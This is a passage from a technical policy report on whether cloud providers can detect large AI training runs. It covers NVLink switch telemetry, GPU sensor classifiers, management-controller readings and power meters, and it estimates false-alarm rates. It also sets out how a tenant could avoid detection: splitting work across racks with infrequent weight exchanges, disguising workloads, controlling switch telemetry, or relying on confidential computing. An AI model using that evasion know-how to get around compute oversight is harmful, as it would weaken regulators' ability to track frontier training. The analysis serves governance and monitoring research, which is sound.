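An Ironwood pod could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 68 days in 8-bit, or 136 days in 16-bit. A provider can therefore infer very little from a quiet network between TPU pods about whether a tenant is training a large model. However, the tenant would have to rent a whole pod to do this, and the provider would probably notice such a large order.

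Processor count alone is a poor guide to how much training a system can do. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 has more than five times as many processors as a Vera Rubin NVL72, but its 16-bit peak of about 300 PFLOP/s is only slightly higher, because each Huawei processor is much slower.

Companies planned several larger or faster domains for late 2026 and after. AMD scheduled its 72-GPU Helios rack for the second half of 2026. With a planned 8-bit peak of 1.4 exaFLOP/s, it would take about 207 days to perform 10^25 operations. Huawei scheduled the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 processors, for the end of 2026. With a planned 8 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit, it would take 36 days to perform 10^25 operations and about a year to perform 10^26.

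NVIDIA's plans are harder to follow because it changed how it counts GPUs. Wccftech, a hardware news site, described a forthcoming "Vera Rubin NVL144" with 3.6 exaFLOP/s for 4-bit inference. NVIDIA now sells this rack as the NVL72. Each Rubin GPU contains two large chips, which the old name counted separately.

The newer name Kyber NVL144 refers to a different rack with 144 full GPUs. According to Wccftech, the GPU planned for it, Rubin Ultra, has twice the 4-bit speed of Rubin. If 8-bit training speed also doubles, the rack could reach the EU's higher threshold of 10^25 operations in about 57 days. It would be the first NVIDIA rack to do so comfortably within 90 days. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted rumors that the rack would be delayed from 2027 to 2028, which NVIDIA's chief executive did not address.

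The 1,152-GPU domain that NVIDIA plans after that could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days at 4-bit precision, even if its GPUs were no faster than today's Rubin. By then, a provider that monitored only the scale-out fabric could miss a run large enough to fall under California's law.

### Many racks working separately

One objection is that a tenant doesn't need a larger domain, because it could rent many racks and run a separate job in each. In 90 days, 179 GB200 racks running in 16-bit, or 26 Vera Rubin racks running in 8-bit, would together perform 10^26 operations without sending gradients between racks.

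But 26 racks that never exchange results produce 26 separate models, each trained with less than 4 × 10^24 operations. Asking all 26 the same question and taking the most common answer might help a little, but it wouldn't match a single model trained with 10^26 operations. To train a model like that, the racks have to exchange results during training.

Racks don't have to share data at every step, however. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of GPUs train on their own for hundreds of steps before they combine their changes to the weights. For a 70-billion-weight model with 2 bytes per weight, each exchange would involve about 140 GB per rack. If the racks exchanged data every 500 steps and each step took 10 seconds, they would communicate once every 83 minutes. A tenant could send the data over the storage network, where it might resemble an ordinary checkpoint.

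Racks can also contribute without exchanging weights. Twenty racks might generate and check synthetic data for a model that trains in another rack. A trillion tokens of text take about 4 TB, no more than the checkpoints of a large training job. If the data is not public, the Commission's guidelines would count all of that work toward the 10^25 threshold, including the work spent on text that the developer discarded. They also count the computation behind every set of weights that a developer merges into a new model. A provider that saw only the fabric would have little reason to connect the racks, although its billing records might show that the same customer rented all of them.

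## Who controls the NVLink switches and what they record

A training run that fits in one rack may send almost no traffic over the scale-out fabric, but its GPUs still communicate through the NVLink switches, which count the bytes on every port. Whether a provider can read those counts depends largely on where the switches are. In an 8-GPU server, they are inside the machine that the tenant rents, but an NVL72 has them in separate trays, so a provider can rent out all 72 GPUs and keep control of the switches.

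### Switches inside an 8-GPU server

NVSwitches need software to configure the connections between GPUs. On 8-GPU servers, the main program is Fabric Manager, which also monitors the links for errors. *NVIDIA Fabric Manager* (NVIDIA, 2019), a guide revised until at least March 2025, describes four ways to run it.

In the default bare-metal setup, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the server, and Fabric Manager is an ordinary service in that operating system. A tenant with full control of the machine installs Fabric Manager, can stop it, and reads its logs. On servers with B200 or B300 GPUs, monitoring tools in the same operating system can also fetch port counters from the switches. The provider can't use these tools unless the tenant gives it access.

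A provider that rents out virtual machines has three other choices. With full passthrough, it gives the tenant's virtual machine both the GPUs and the switches. With a shared NVSwitch, it gives the tenant only the GPUs and runs the switches from a small virtual machine of its own, called a service VM. With virtual GPUs, the provider's host software manages both the switches and the physical GPUs.

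| Arrangement | Who runs Fabric Manager | Who can read the switches |
|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Whoever controls the operating system, often the tenant | The same party |
| Full passthrough | The tenant | The tenant, while the provider can monitor errors separately |
| Shared NVSwitch | The provider, in a service VM | The provider |
| Virtual GPUs | The provider, on the host | The provider |

NVIDIA suggests two ways for a provider to monitor errors under full passthrough. The provider can run NVIDIA's monitoring software inside the tenant's virtual machine, which requires the tenant's cooperation, or use a management connection that bypasses the tenant's operating system. NVIDIA presents this connection as a way to find faults in the GPUs and switches, so it may not also report byte counts.

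NVIDIA recommends the shared arrangement, which is also much better for monitoring. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)*, a guide to an open-source cloud platform, follows this model and notes that tenants' machines can't see the switches. On H100 and later servers, the service VM also receives requests from the tenant's GPUs, which send special packets over NVLink when a job needs the switch to add up numbers, a feature called in-switch reduction. A provider could in principle log these requests, although NVIDIA doesn't describe them as a monitoring tool.

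### The switch trays of an NVL72

Each of the nine switch trays in an NVL72 runs its own operating system, NVOS. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Management Software (NMX + NetQ)*, one of the trays acts as the leader and runs two services for the rack. NMX-Controller (NMX-C) configures the NVLink network, roughly as Fabric Manager does in a server, and NMX-Telemetry (NMX-T) collects measurements. A tenant can have full control of all 18 compute trays without a login on any switch tray.

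The sample output in NVIDIA's *NVLink Interface Commands* lists the bytes and packets that went in and out of one port, the packets the port dropped, and many kinds of errors. It also separates unicast packets, which have one destination, from multicast packets, which go to several. The port runs at 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s, the speed of one NVLink in each direction. None of the fields gives a packet's destination or contents.

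NMX-T brings these records together for the whole rack. NVIDIA's *Collected Data* lists NVLink measurements, messages from the switch trays and system logs. An early release, version 0.8.0, added port counters for individual GPUs, CPUs and switches, and counters for in-switch reductions, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Feature History* (2025). NVIDIA distributes the full list of metrics through its customer portal, so NMX-T may record more than these examples. NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation v1.2.3* also mentions "application workload usage" among what the service can stream.

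A provider can get the data out in several ways:

- It can poll a web address on the leader switch. NVIDIA's *Prometheus Metrics Endpoint* explains that this returns only the latest sample, so the provider has to store the history itself.
- It can subscribe to a stream. In the format that NVIDIA's *gRPC Interface* describes, each record has a timestamp and identifies the device and port.
- It can have NMX-T send the data to an outside database, an option in NVIDIA's *Telemetry Collection Configuration*.
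- It can collect interface counters directly from a switch through another service, which is on by default according to NVIDIA's *gNMI Streaming*.

By default, NMX-T takes a sample every 60 seconds. An administrator can change the interval, but NVIDIA defines it as a whole number of seconds, so the minimum is presumably one second. The timestamps are in microseconds, but this doesn't make the samples more frequent.

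The same configuration file can turn off all telemetry, or only the GPU or switch counters, so whoever administers the leader switch controls the record as well as the network. The streaming interface is on by default, without encryption or authentication, and NVIDIA's *NMX Telemetry (NMX-T) Documentation* classes it as public rather than internal to the switch. A provider that doesn't isolate its management network could let one tenant read another's traffic counts.

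A provider may have NMX-T running in every rack and still keep no history of NVLink traffic. NVIDIA's guide for operators, *How to Choose Full-Stack Observability for NVIDIA AI Factories*, treats NMX as necessary for monitoring rack-scale NVLink but advises adding such tools "only when needed, not by default". NVIDIA's cluster management software collects only some of the metrics. NVIDIA's sample output from that software contains ten types of count, such as the number of healthy GPUs, none of which measures traffic.

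These tools should carry over to newer hardware, since NVIDIA's current NVOS manual also refers readers to documents for Vera Rubin's switches. NVIDIA's *NVLink Interface* describes front-panel NVLink ports that can connect switches in different racks, where the design allows it. If NVIDIA builds multi-rack domains this way, the operator could probably count the traffic between racks too.

### How partitions assign GPUs to tenants

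A byte count is more useful if the provider knows which tenant's traffic it covers. This is clear when one tenant rents a whole rack. When several tenants share a rack, the provider can use partitions, which NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes as hardware isolation between groups of GPUs. Each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time, and each NVLink serves only one tenant. A partition can contain any set of compute trays in the rack but can't extend to another NVLink domain.

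To split a rack in half, an administrator would do the following:

1. Log in to the leader switch and delete the default partition.
2. Create two empty partitions.
3. Assign each GPU to one of them, by its identifier or its location in the rack.
4. Reset the GPUs or restart the compute trays so that the change takes effect.

NVIDIA warns that this disrupts running jobs, so providers are unlikely to do it often. They therefore have a reliable list of which GPUs can communicate over NVLink, which they can use to add up the port counters for each tenant, though not for separate jobs that one tenant runs in the same partition.

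Tenants can manage their own partitions without logging in to the switches, which the provider keeps. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partitioning*, which covers software for operating data centers, describes how the operator sets up the NMX services and the tenant creates "logical partitions" through a separate interface. NVIDIA also gives the operator a command to look up where a machine's GPUs are in the NVLink domain.

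Partitions could also move traffic back onto the scale-out fabric. Suppose a provider divides a rack into nine partitions of 8 GPUs, and a tenant trains a model with a full copy on each of the 72 GPUs. By the earlier formula, 8/71 of the gradient traffic, or about 11%, would have to cross the fabric, compared with none in an undivided rack. But partitioning would take away much of what the tenant is paying for, so a provider seems unlikely to do it just to improve monitoring.

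### What NVIDIA requires of cloud partners

The best public evidence that providers can collect NVLink data comes from NVIDIA's requirements for the cloud companies that rent GPUs to its DGX Cloud service. NVIDIA (2026) sets them out in *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*. Version 2.4, from September 2026, requires these companies to provide:

- telemetry from the NVSwitch fabric, for GB200 and later clusters
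- logs from Fabric Manager and the subnet manager for the NVLink domain, where applicable
- at least 99.95% of all required telemetry records within 120 seconds of the measurement
- an identifier for the NVLink domain of each compute node
- continuous monitoring of the infrastructure that needs no software inside tenants' workloads and no data from their schedulers

NVIDIA is the tenant in this arrangement. Although it designed the switches, it asks the provider to send it their readings, which suggests that the provider normally controls the switch trays. The requirement for NVSwitch telemetry also starts with the GB200, the generation in which the switches moved out of the rented machine.

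The domain identifier is mainly for placing jobs efficiently. A provider could also use it in classification to see which trays to treat as one server, so that Huawei Cloud's method doesn't split one job into several.

NVIDIA has tightened the delivery rule. An earlier version applied the 120-second limit to NVIDIA's preferred delivery method, while the current version applies it to all required telemetry and adds the 99.95% target. The limit covers how late data may arrive, but not how often the provider measures. A provider could comply by sampling once a minute and delivering each reading within two minutes.

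The public text of version 2.4 doesn't show whether the required metrics include bytes per port, because NVIDIA gives each partner the list separately. NVIDIA also tells partners to keep telemetry for investigations, but the text doesn't appear to specify for how many days.

These terms bind only companies that sell capacity to NVIDIA, but NVIDIA also publishes them as an industry reference and wants partners to offer the same services to all their customers. It checks some requirements with automated tests and others through partner self-assessment. The document is therefore good evidence that a cloud company can collect NVLink telemetry from outside the tenant's software, but not that every provider does.

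### What 1,296 ports would show of a training job

Each of the 1,296 NVLinks in a GB200 rack ends at a switch port. A provider that recorded how many bytes entered and left each port every second would collect about 1.8 GB of raw data a day, assuming 8 bytes per count. That is easy to store, but it is harder to tell how much a provider could learn from it.

Small models are probably the easiest case. If a tenant trains a model with 8 billion weights and puts a full copy on each of the 72 GPUs, the GPUs need to communicate only to combine gradients. With 4 million tokens per training step and 40% utilization, a step takes about 2.7 seconds. Each GPU sends about 32 GB per step, which takes around 35 milliseconds at full speed. Counters read every second would show heavy traffic in some readings and almost none in the others, on every port at once. Inference with the same model would hardly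 use NVLink, because the model fits on one GPU.

A larger model is harder to recognize. Suppose the tenant trains a dense model with 70 billion weights in the same rack, using nine copies that each occupy 8 GPUs. With 4 million tokens per step, a step takes about 23 seconds, and each GPU sends roughly the following:

| Traffic | Data sent per GPU in each step |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 4.1 TB |
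| Gradient exchange | 31 GB |

The first figure assumes four all-reduces in each of 80 layers, as in the scheme described earlier, and 8,192 2-byte numbers for every token. Each GPU then sends about 9.2 MB per token, and each copy of the model processes about 444,000 tokens per step.

Gradients, the only part of this traffic that is specific to training, make up less than 1% of it. Tensor parallelism uses about 175 GB/s per GPU on average. If the GPUs exchange gradients in one short burst, a one-second reading that contains the burst would be about 14% higher than the others. A provider might notice this increase if it recurred every 23 seconds. If the software spread the exchange over five seconds, the increase would be under 4%. At the default reading interval of 60 seconds, one extra burst would change a reading by about 0.3%.

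Reading NVLink traffic in addition to the scale-out fabric makes gradients harder to find, because the NVLink switches carry all the heavy traffic that used to obscure gradients on the fabric. The two records would therefore work best together, since the fabric would show which racks synchronize and the NVLink ports would show how heavily the GPUs in each rack communicate.

NVLink counters would at least help a provider interpret a quiet fabric. If 100 racks send little data to one another, NVLink readings would show whether the 72 GPUs in each rack are working together or mostly running separate small jobs. The main explanations for heavy NVLink traffic in every rack would be training and inference with large models. Traffic that stays steady for weeks would suggest training, as it does on the fabric. But this is far from proof, because a tenant that generates synthetic data around the clock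 could produce an equally steady record.

The counters also give little information about which GPUs communicate with each other. Each GPU can send to 71 others, so there are 5,112 possible sender-receiver pairs. If the GPUs spread their data evenly over all 18 switches, a GPU's 18 ports show nearly the same numbers. The 1,296 ports then give only 144 useful totals, one for data sent and one for data received by each GPU. Many different traffic patterns would produce the same totals. For example, nine groups of 8 GPUs could produce the same totals as one group of 72 if each GPU sent the same amount in both cases.

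Other records might fill part of this gap. NVIDIA's *NVLink Info* lists fields for configuring in-switch reductions, including what appear to be multicast group numbers for each port. If a provider can read these on an NVL72, it could see which GPUs have formed a group, but only for jobs that use the feature. Reduction counters could help distinguish tensor parallelism, which adds up numbers, from expert parallelism, which mostly moves tokens. Neither the group numbers nor the counters would establish whether the job is training.

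In-switch reduction also makes byte counts harder to interpret. As on the scale-out fabric, it nearly halves the data that each GPU in a large group has to send. A provider that estimated the amount of training from NVLink traffic could therefore be wrong by a factor of nearly two, even if its other assumptions were correct.

No one seems to have published a test of how well jobs can be classified from NVSwitch counters on an NVL72. The examples above suggest that one-second readings would add useful evidence, particularly about small models, but the examples are calculations based on simplified assumptions. Real jobs pause, restart and overlap communication with computation.

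### How large cloud companies divide control

How large cloud companies rent out NVL72 racks suggests that they keep control of the NVLink switches. Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave all rent out GB200 racks by the compute tray. Microsoft, Google and Amazon provide each tray as a cloud instance. Oracle and CoreWeave provide it as bare metal, which gives the tenant more control of the machine but not necessarily of the rack. None of these products seems to include a login to the switch trays.

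Amazon sells NVLink domains of 36 or 72 GPUs as "UltraServers". Oracle's management interface lists each domain as a "GPU memory fabric", so customers can request trays that share one. Both companies therefore need to track which trays share a domain, whatever else they record. CoreWeave's monitoring service shows customers NVLink performance in real time, which is more direct evidence that a provider can collect such data from racks it rents out.

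Some of the same companies give tenants much more control on older hardware. Amazon instructs tenants to install Fabric Manager on 8-GPU servers with A100 or H100 GPUs, and Microsoft includes it in its system images for similar machines. This fits the full-passthrough arrangement, in which the tenant runs the switches. For these companies, the move to NVL72 racks took traffic off the scale-out fabric but probably gave them better access to NVLink.

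None of the five appears to publish how often it reads the NVLink counters, how long it keeps the readings, or whether it uses them for anything except finding faults. It is easier to infer from their products how control is divided than how the five use it.

### When a provider cannot read or use the counters

A provider's access to NVLink switch telemetry depends on its contract with the tenant. A large AI developer may want to manage whole racks itself, including the leader switch, so that it can repair faults quickly and tune the network. The developer could then turn telemetry off, sample less often or send the provider only selected records. A provider could insist on its own read-only feed, but the feed would still rely on software the tenant administers. This gap is serious because the customers with the most bargaining power to demand such control are also the most likely to train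 leading models.

Confidential computing also limits monitoring, because it uses encryption and hardware checks to protect a tenant's data from everyone else, including the provider. On H100 GPUs, NVIDIA's confidential mode disables performance counters because an attacker might infer secrets from them. H100s don't encrypt NVLink traffic, so confidential jobs on 8-GPU servers require the tenant's virtual machine to control all the GPUs and switches. NVIDIA added NVLink encryption with Blackwell, and it advertises the Vera Rubin NVL72 as its first rack-scale system with confidential computing.

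Encryption alone wouldn't stop a provider from counting bytes. A switch needs a packet's destination to forward it, and can measure the packet's size without decrypting its contents. Port counters don't record contents, so the provider would lose little information. However, encryption could affect in-switch reduction, because a switch ordinarily can't add numbers it can't decrypt.

The greater risk is that NVIDIA may restrict the counters too. Its reason for disabling performance counters on H100 GPUs applies to some extent to switches, since detailed traffic counts can also reveal what a job is doing. From the tenant's point of view, confidential computing should prevent the provider from classifying jobs. It is unclear how much per-port detail an operator can read when a Vera Rubin rack runs in confidential computing mode. Coarse totals might be a reasonable compromise, but one-minute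 averages would hide most of the periodic traffic pattern that makes training recognizable.

Privacy terms may also limit what a provider can do with readings it already has. NVIDIA's requirements for cloud partners define tenant data to include "data generated specifically through the tenant's use of a service", along with its metadata, unless the contract excludes it. NVLink byte counts from a tenant's job could well fall under that definition. The same document requires providers to monitor their equipment, so collecting the counts to find faults is acceptable. Using them to judge what a tenant is training, or reporting the result to a government, is a different purpose and might require the tenant's agreement or a legal duty.

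Alibaba Cloud's fault-finding system analyzes tenants' network traffic without looking inside their models. A provider could cite it as a precedent for reading NVLink counters, which reveal less than direct access to a tenant's software. The argument is weaker if the provider wants to check on the tenant rather than keep its job running.

### Ethernet-based links and Google's interconnect

Access may change again as other companies build large scale-up domains without NVLink. A group including AMD, Google, Microsoft and Amazon supports UALink, an open standard for direct memory access between AI chips. UALink's first full specification, from April 2025, allows up to 1,024 chips in a domain. It uses Ethernet's physical signaling but has its own rules for packets, so ordinary Ethernet monitoring tools won't automatically work on it.

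Other designs stay closer to Ethernet. In October 2025, the Open Compute Project started ESUN (Ethernet for Scale-Up Networking) to agree on how Ethernet switches should handle this traffic. Its founding members include AMD, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Oracle. Broadcom also has its own framework for the same purpose. AMD's Helios rack carries UALink traffic over Ethernet switches.

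For a provider, the main advantage of Ethernet would be familiarity, since cloud companies already run their own software on Ethernet switches. Many of these switches can sample packets as well as count bytes. An Ethernet packet normally identifies its sender and receiver, so sampling could show which chips communicate, which NVLink port counters can't. Each link carries millions of packets per second, so sampling one in several thousand would quickly reveal the main patterns.

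This advantage isn't guaranteed. Designers of scale-up networks want very small headers and very short delays, and may leave out features that ordinary data center switches have. Existing tools might also misread the shortened headers until vendors update the tools. If the provider gives the tenant control of the rack's switches, it makes little difference whether the switches use NVLink or Ethernet.

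In Google's TPU systems, by contrast, each chip within a block of 64 connects directly to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid and forwards data meant for chips farther away. Optical switches connect the blocks by redirecting light with tiny mirrors. They don't process packets, so they can't count bytes for each sender and receiver as an electronic switch could. The most useful traffic counters would have to be on the TPUs themselves.

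Google is unusually well placed to read such counters because it designs the chips, writes their low-level software and runs the cloud service. The grid could also make the counts more informative than those from NVSwitches. Each chip has only a few links, each going in a particular direction, so uneven traffic might show which groups of chips exchange the most data. But a link also carries data that a chip is forwarding for others, which would make it harder to tell where the data came from.

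## Detecting training from GPU and power readings instead

A provider that can't read the NVLink switches, or can't learn enough from them, may still be able to recognize training from the GPUs' own sensors. On machines with up to 8 GPUs, readings such as power draw and memory use distinguish training from other work very well. It is less certain that they would on an NVL72. A provider's access to these readings also depends partly on who runs the operating system.

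### Rahman and Tajdari's experiment

The most thorough public test is Rahman and Tajdari's, presented in June 2026. They report 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, taking about 117 GPU-hours in total. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the GPU was doing.

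Once a second, they recorded nine readings from each GPU through NVML, NVIDIA's standard monitoring library:

- how busy the GPU's processors were
- how busy its memory was
- how much memory was in use
- power draw
- temperature
- the clock speeds of the processors and the memory (two readings)
- data sent and received over PCI Express (two readings)

Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the job, and none of them reveals the model's weights or training data. The software takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and calculates 166 statistics from them, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then classifies the GPU as training or not. In the version Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use, one forest separates AI from other work and a second separates training from inference.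 The second forest uses only patterns over time, not absolute levels such as the number of watts.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate on runs it had not learned from. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Five-second windows were almost as accurate as 30-second ones. When Rahman and Tajdari left one GPU model out of the learning data and tested the classifier on that model, accuracy was above 99% in every case. A provider might therefore not need new examples for each new GPU, but it would need examples from similar hardware, because classifiers that had learned from a single consumer GPU often failed on data center GPUs.

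Detection of disguised workloads that the classifier had not learned from fell to 43–87% in the hardest round of tests.

### Why training leaves a trace

Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass and an update of the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation. The update stands out most in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. They expect memory speed to limit the update, since the GPU does little arithmetic on each number it fetches. Power draw therefore drops briefly and rises again when the next step begins.

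Training and inference also differ in memory use. With the standard method described earlier, training needs about 16 bytes per weight, while inference in 16-bit precision needs 2 bytes per weight plus a cache for the text being processed. A training job typically allocates its memory early and keeps it. Rahman and Tajdari added statistics on how quickly memory use levels off because these helped with some of the hardest cases.

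High activity alone doesn't identify training, because a GPU processing long prompts can be just as busy as one that is training. Of the 286 configurations of inference and similar work that Rahman and Tajdari tried on an H100, 101 had a ratio of computation to memory traffic in the same range as training. Total energy is also a poor guide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that it puts only a weak limit on how much undeclared computation a machine could have done.

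The pattern over time is more useful, but the readings have to be frequent enough to show it. If a training step takes 10 seconds, one reading per second gives 10 readings per step, and a 30-second window covers three steps. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes about 23 seconds per step on a GB200 rack, so a 30-second window might contain only one weight update. Longer windows would help with jobs like this, and Rahman and Tajdari found no loss of accuracy with windows of up to two minutes.

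### Whether the result carries over to 72 GPUs

Rahman and Tajdari trained models with up to 70 billion weights, but they did not test a job on an NVL72 or any other job that spans several machines. A GPU in a larger group still has to do the backward pass and the weight update, so most of the trace should remain. But at least three things could change.

The first is the effect of NVLink traffic. The classifier can recognize this traffic only indirectly, probably because a GPU waiting for data does less arithmetic and draws less power. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, but the paper doesn't show how much NVLink traffic contributed to that result. The waiting pattern could look different with 72 GPUs, especially if the software exchanges data while the GPUs are still calculating.

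On recent hardware, a provider could get NVLink traffic readings from the GPU, without access to the switch trays. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) lists NVLink data sent and received among the readings available since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

An ordinary 8-GPU server passes data between its CPUs and GPUs over PCI Express. A GB200 rack uses a faster direct link instead, so the two PCI Express readings among the nine would probably show much less activity. A classifier trained on 8-GPU servers might misinterpret this, although it could learn the new pattern from examples.

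The third and probably most serious problem is inference at large scale. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they didn't test services that answer many users at once. Such services often dedicate some GPUs to prefill (reading prompts), the part of inference that most resembles training.

Kimpson applied two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp to his own recordings of a GPU. The one that had learned from disguised training labeled 100% of the prefill recordings as training. The other labeled only 2.4% of them as training, but it entirely missed one of his three runs in which training and inference shared a GPU. Kimpson tested only one small model on one GPU. His recordings also differed from those the classifiers had learned from, but a provider would face the same mismatch whenever a tenant ran something unfamiliar.

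### Who can take the readings

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the tenant doesn't control the operating system. That is true of a managed service, in which the provider runs the machines and the tenant submits jobs, but not of bare-metal rental or a virtual machine with direct access to the GPUs, because there the tenant runs the GPU driver.

Most GPU monitoring today runs on the host. One early attempt by a provider was Moneo, which Microsoft used on Azure servers with eight A100 GPUs each (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, *Moneo*, 2022). Small programs on every server read the counters for the GPUs, NVLink, PCI Express and InfiniBand, and sent the results to separate management machines. The programs used no more than 0.1% of a server's CPU and memory, and training speed with and without them differed by less than 2%. Moneo did not need to modify the tenant's software or record its data.

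Moneo shows that a cloud company could collect most of the relevant readings four years ago, but the system was designed to find underused hardware, not to tell training from inference. To save resources, it took readings less often when a job's peak activity was steady, and it treated occasional low values as unimportant. This would make training harder to identify, because those low values could include the brief drops that help distinguish it. Moneo also shows that a common measure of how busy a GPU is can be misleading. For one mixture-of-experts model, this measure averaged about 90% while only about 20% of the GPU's processing units were active.

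Newer tools also depend on the host. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence monitoring service relies on a software agent, and NVIDIA described the service as optional when announcing it in December 2025. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, a guide to an open-source monitoring system, describes reading the GPU driver on each machine every 10 seconds by default. At that rate, a 30-second window would contain three values per signal instead of 30, and the rhythm of 10-second training steps would be almost invisible.

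A tenant with full control of the operating system could also stop the monitoring software or feed it false values. Gargiulo and Kulp consider this the main weakness of software readings, since a better classifier can't correct false data. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores an alternative for cases where neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. It uses test computations whose timing reveals how heavily other work is using the GPU. These give indirect signs of activity and may be more useful as a supplement to software readings than as a replacement.

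### Readings from the management controller

The provider's best alternative to host software is probably the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to monitor and restart a server. It has its own network connection and keeps working whichever operating system the tenant installs. A provider that rents out bare metal normally keeps control of it.

These controllers report each GPU's current power draw, total energy use and temperature on B200 servers and GB200 racks, according to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, a guide to the controllers' standard interface. On H100 servers, the guide lists average power for each GPU.

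NVIDIA's manual for managing GB200 systems lists many more readings that may be available through the same interface. They include processor activity, memory use, clock speeds and PCI Express traffic, so each of the nine readings seems to have a close equivalent. The manual also lists NVLink traffic and the activity of the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that do most of the arithmetic in AI. A provider that can collect all of this could have better data than Rahman and Tajdari used, without running anything on the tenant's machine.

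NVIDIA doesn't guarantee every reading and warns that the list can change with hardware and firmware. The manual's list doesn't include how often the controller updates each value, and a controller that refreshed its readings every 10 or 20 seconds would miss much of the pattern. No one seems to have published a test of a classifier that uses these readings. Confidential computing might also restrict the more detailed readings, as it does with performance counters on the H100.

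| Source | What it measures | Who usually controls it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host software | All nine readings, and NVLink traffic on newer GPUs | Whoever runs the operating system | A tenant with full control can stop or alter it |
| Management controller | Power and temperature per GPU, possibly equivalents of all nine readings | The provider | Unclear update rate, no published test |
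| Power-shelf meter | Power for the rack's supplies | The provider | Combines all the GPUs in the rack |
| External current probe | Current to one GPU | Whoever installs the probe | Needs physical access to every GPU |

### Measuring electricity outside the GPU

Power-meter readings are harder for a tenant to fake, because the meter doesn't use the GPU's sensors or software. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. Their 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long, covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. Its performance changed little when they kept only one sample in 256. However, installing a probe on each of the 72 GPUs in a rack would be a large and awkward job.

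Kimpson's monitor learns only from declared work. In his main test, it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 short periods of training he had placed among inference, usually within about three seconds. A provider would find the monitor hard to use with ordinary tenants, who don't declare every program they run. When Kimpson left prefill out of the examples of declared work, the monitor flagged all the prefill. It also flagged non-AI work almost continuously, so an alarm means only that the work is unfamiliar.

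A meter for a rack or a whole building would need far less equipment. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tests this idea on simulated data by searching for the rhythm of training in the total power draw. The detection method works as follows:

1. It divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it calculates how strongly the power varies at different frequencies.
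3. It looks for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece, and allows it to drift slowly as the job speeds up or slows down.
4. It reports training if that frequency stands out strongly enough.

The method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window. The meter had to take at least two readings per second and average each over no more than half a second.

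The simulation searched for cycles lasting between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. A job with 10-second steps, like the one in *EROICA*, would fall outside this range, although a longer analysis window could include it. Faster links might also weaken the signal. The method depends on power dropping while GPUs exchange data, and the simulation assumed a drop of about 30%. If NVLink shortens that exchange, or the software overlaps most of it with computation, the drop should be smaller. An NVL72 could therefore make training harder to detect from power readings as well as from network traffic, though no published measurement seems to test this.

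New power supplies create a more immediate problem because they could hide training from a power meter even when the tenant isn't trying to hide it. Electricity companies dislike large, sudden swings in demand, so NVIDIA has added energy storage to the power supplies of the GB300 NVL72 and plans to offer it for the GB200. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia details AI power supply adds Innoscience GaN* explains that with the older GB200 supplies, the power drawn from the grid rises and falls with the rack's consumption. The new design removes those variations, so a meter on the building's side of the supplies might show an almost flat line during training.

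The provider could instead measure power between the stored energy and the GPUs. NVIDIA's manual lists both the input and output power of the supplies in a GB200 system, so the equipment to do this may already exist. But output power could also become smoother. According to eeNews Europe, NVIDIA's system can keep GPUs drawing constant power while they wait for work to resume. Some pauses would then not show up in the GPU's own power readings either, and a classifier would have to rely more on memory use and processor activity.

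### How many false alarms to expect

A 3.06% false-positive rate sounds low, but a provider may have far more jobs that aren't training than jobs that are. If it checks 1,000 jobs that aren't training, and treats the rate as applying once to each job, it should expect about 31 false alarms (1,000 × 0.0306). The share of alarms that are correct depends on how many training jobs are running alongside them:

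| Training jobs per 1,000 other jobs | Training jobs caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 10 | 31 | 24% |
| 100 | 99 | 31 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 31 | 97% |

Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4% of their classifier's alarms were correct, but more than 60% of their runs were training. In a cloud that mainly serves inference, a much smaller share of alarms would be correct.

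*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data (2025)* analyzed 75,703 jobs from one month on Perlmutter, a US government supercomputer. If none of them had been training, the same error rate would have produced about 2,300 false alarms. Many jobs on a scientific supercomputer are short, so a cloud provider with longer rentals might have fewer to check. The provider may also not know how many jobs there are. Jiang and colleagues, whose software identified training jobs at Huawei Cloud, note that a provider sees which machines a tenant rents but not the separate jobs on them.

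This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the 3.06% appears to apply to each 30-second window rather than to a whole job. A job that runs for a day has 2,880 windows, about 88 of which would be false alarms at that rate. If the provider acted on every flagged window, it would eventually treat nearly every long job as suspicious.

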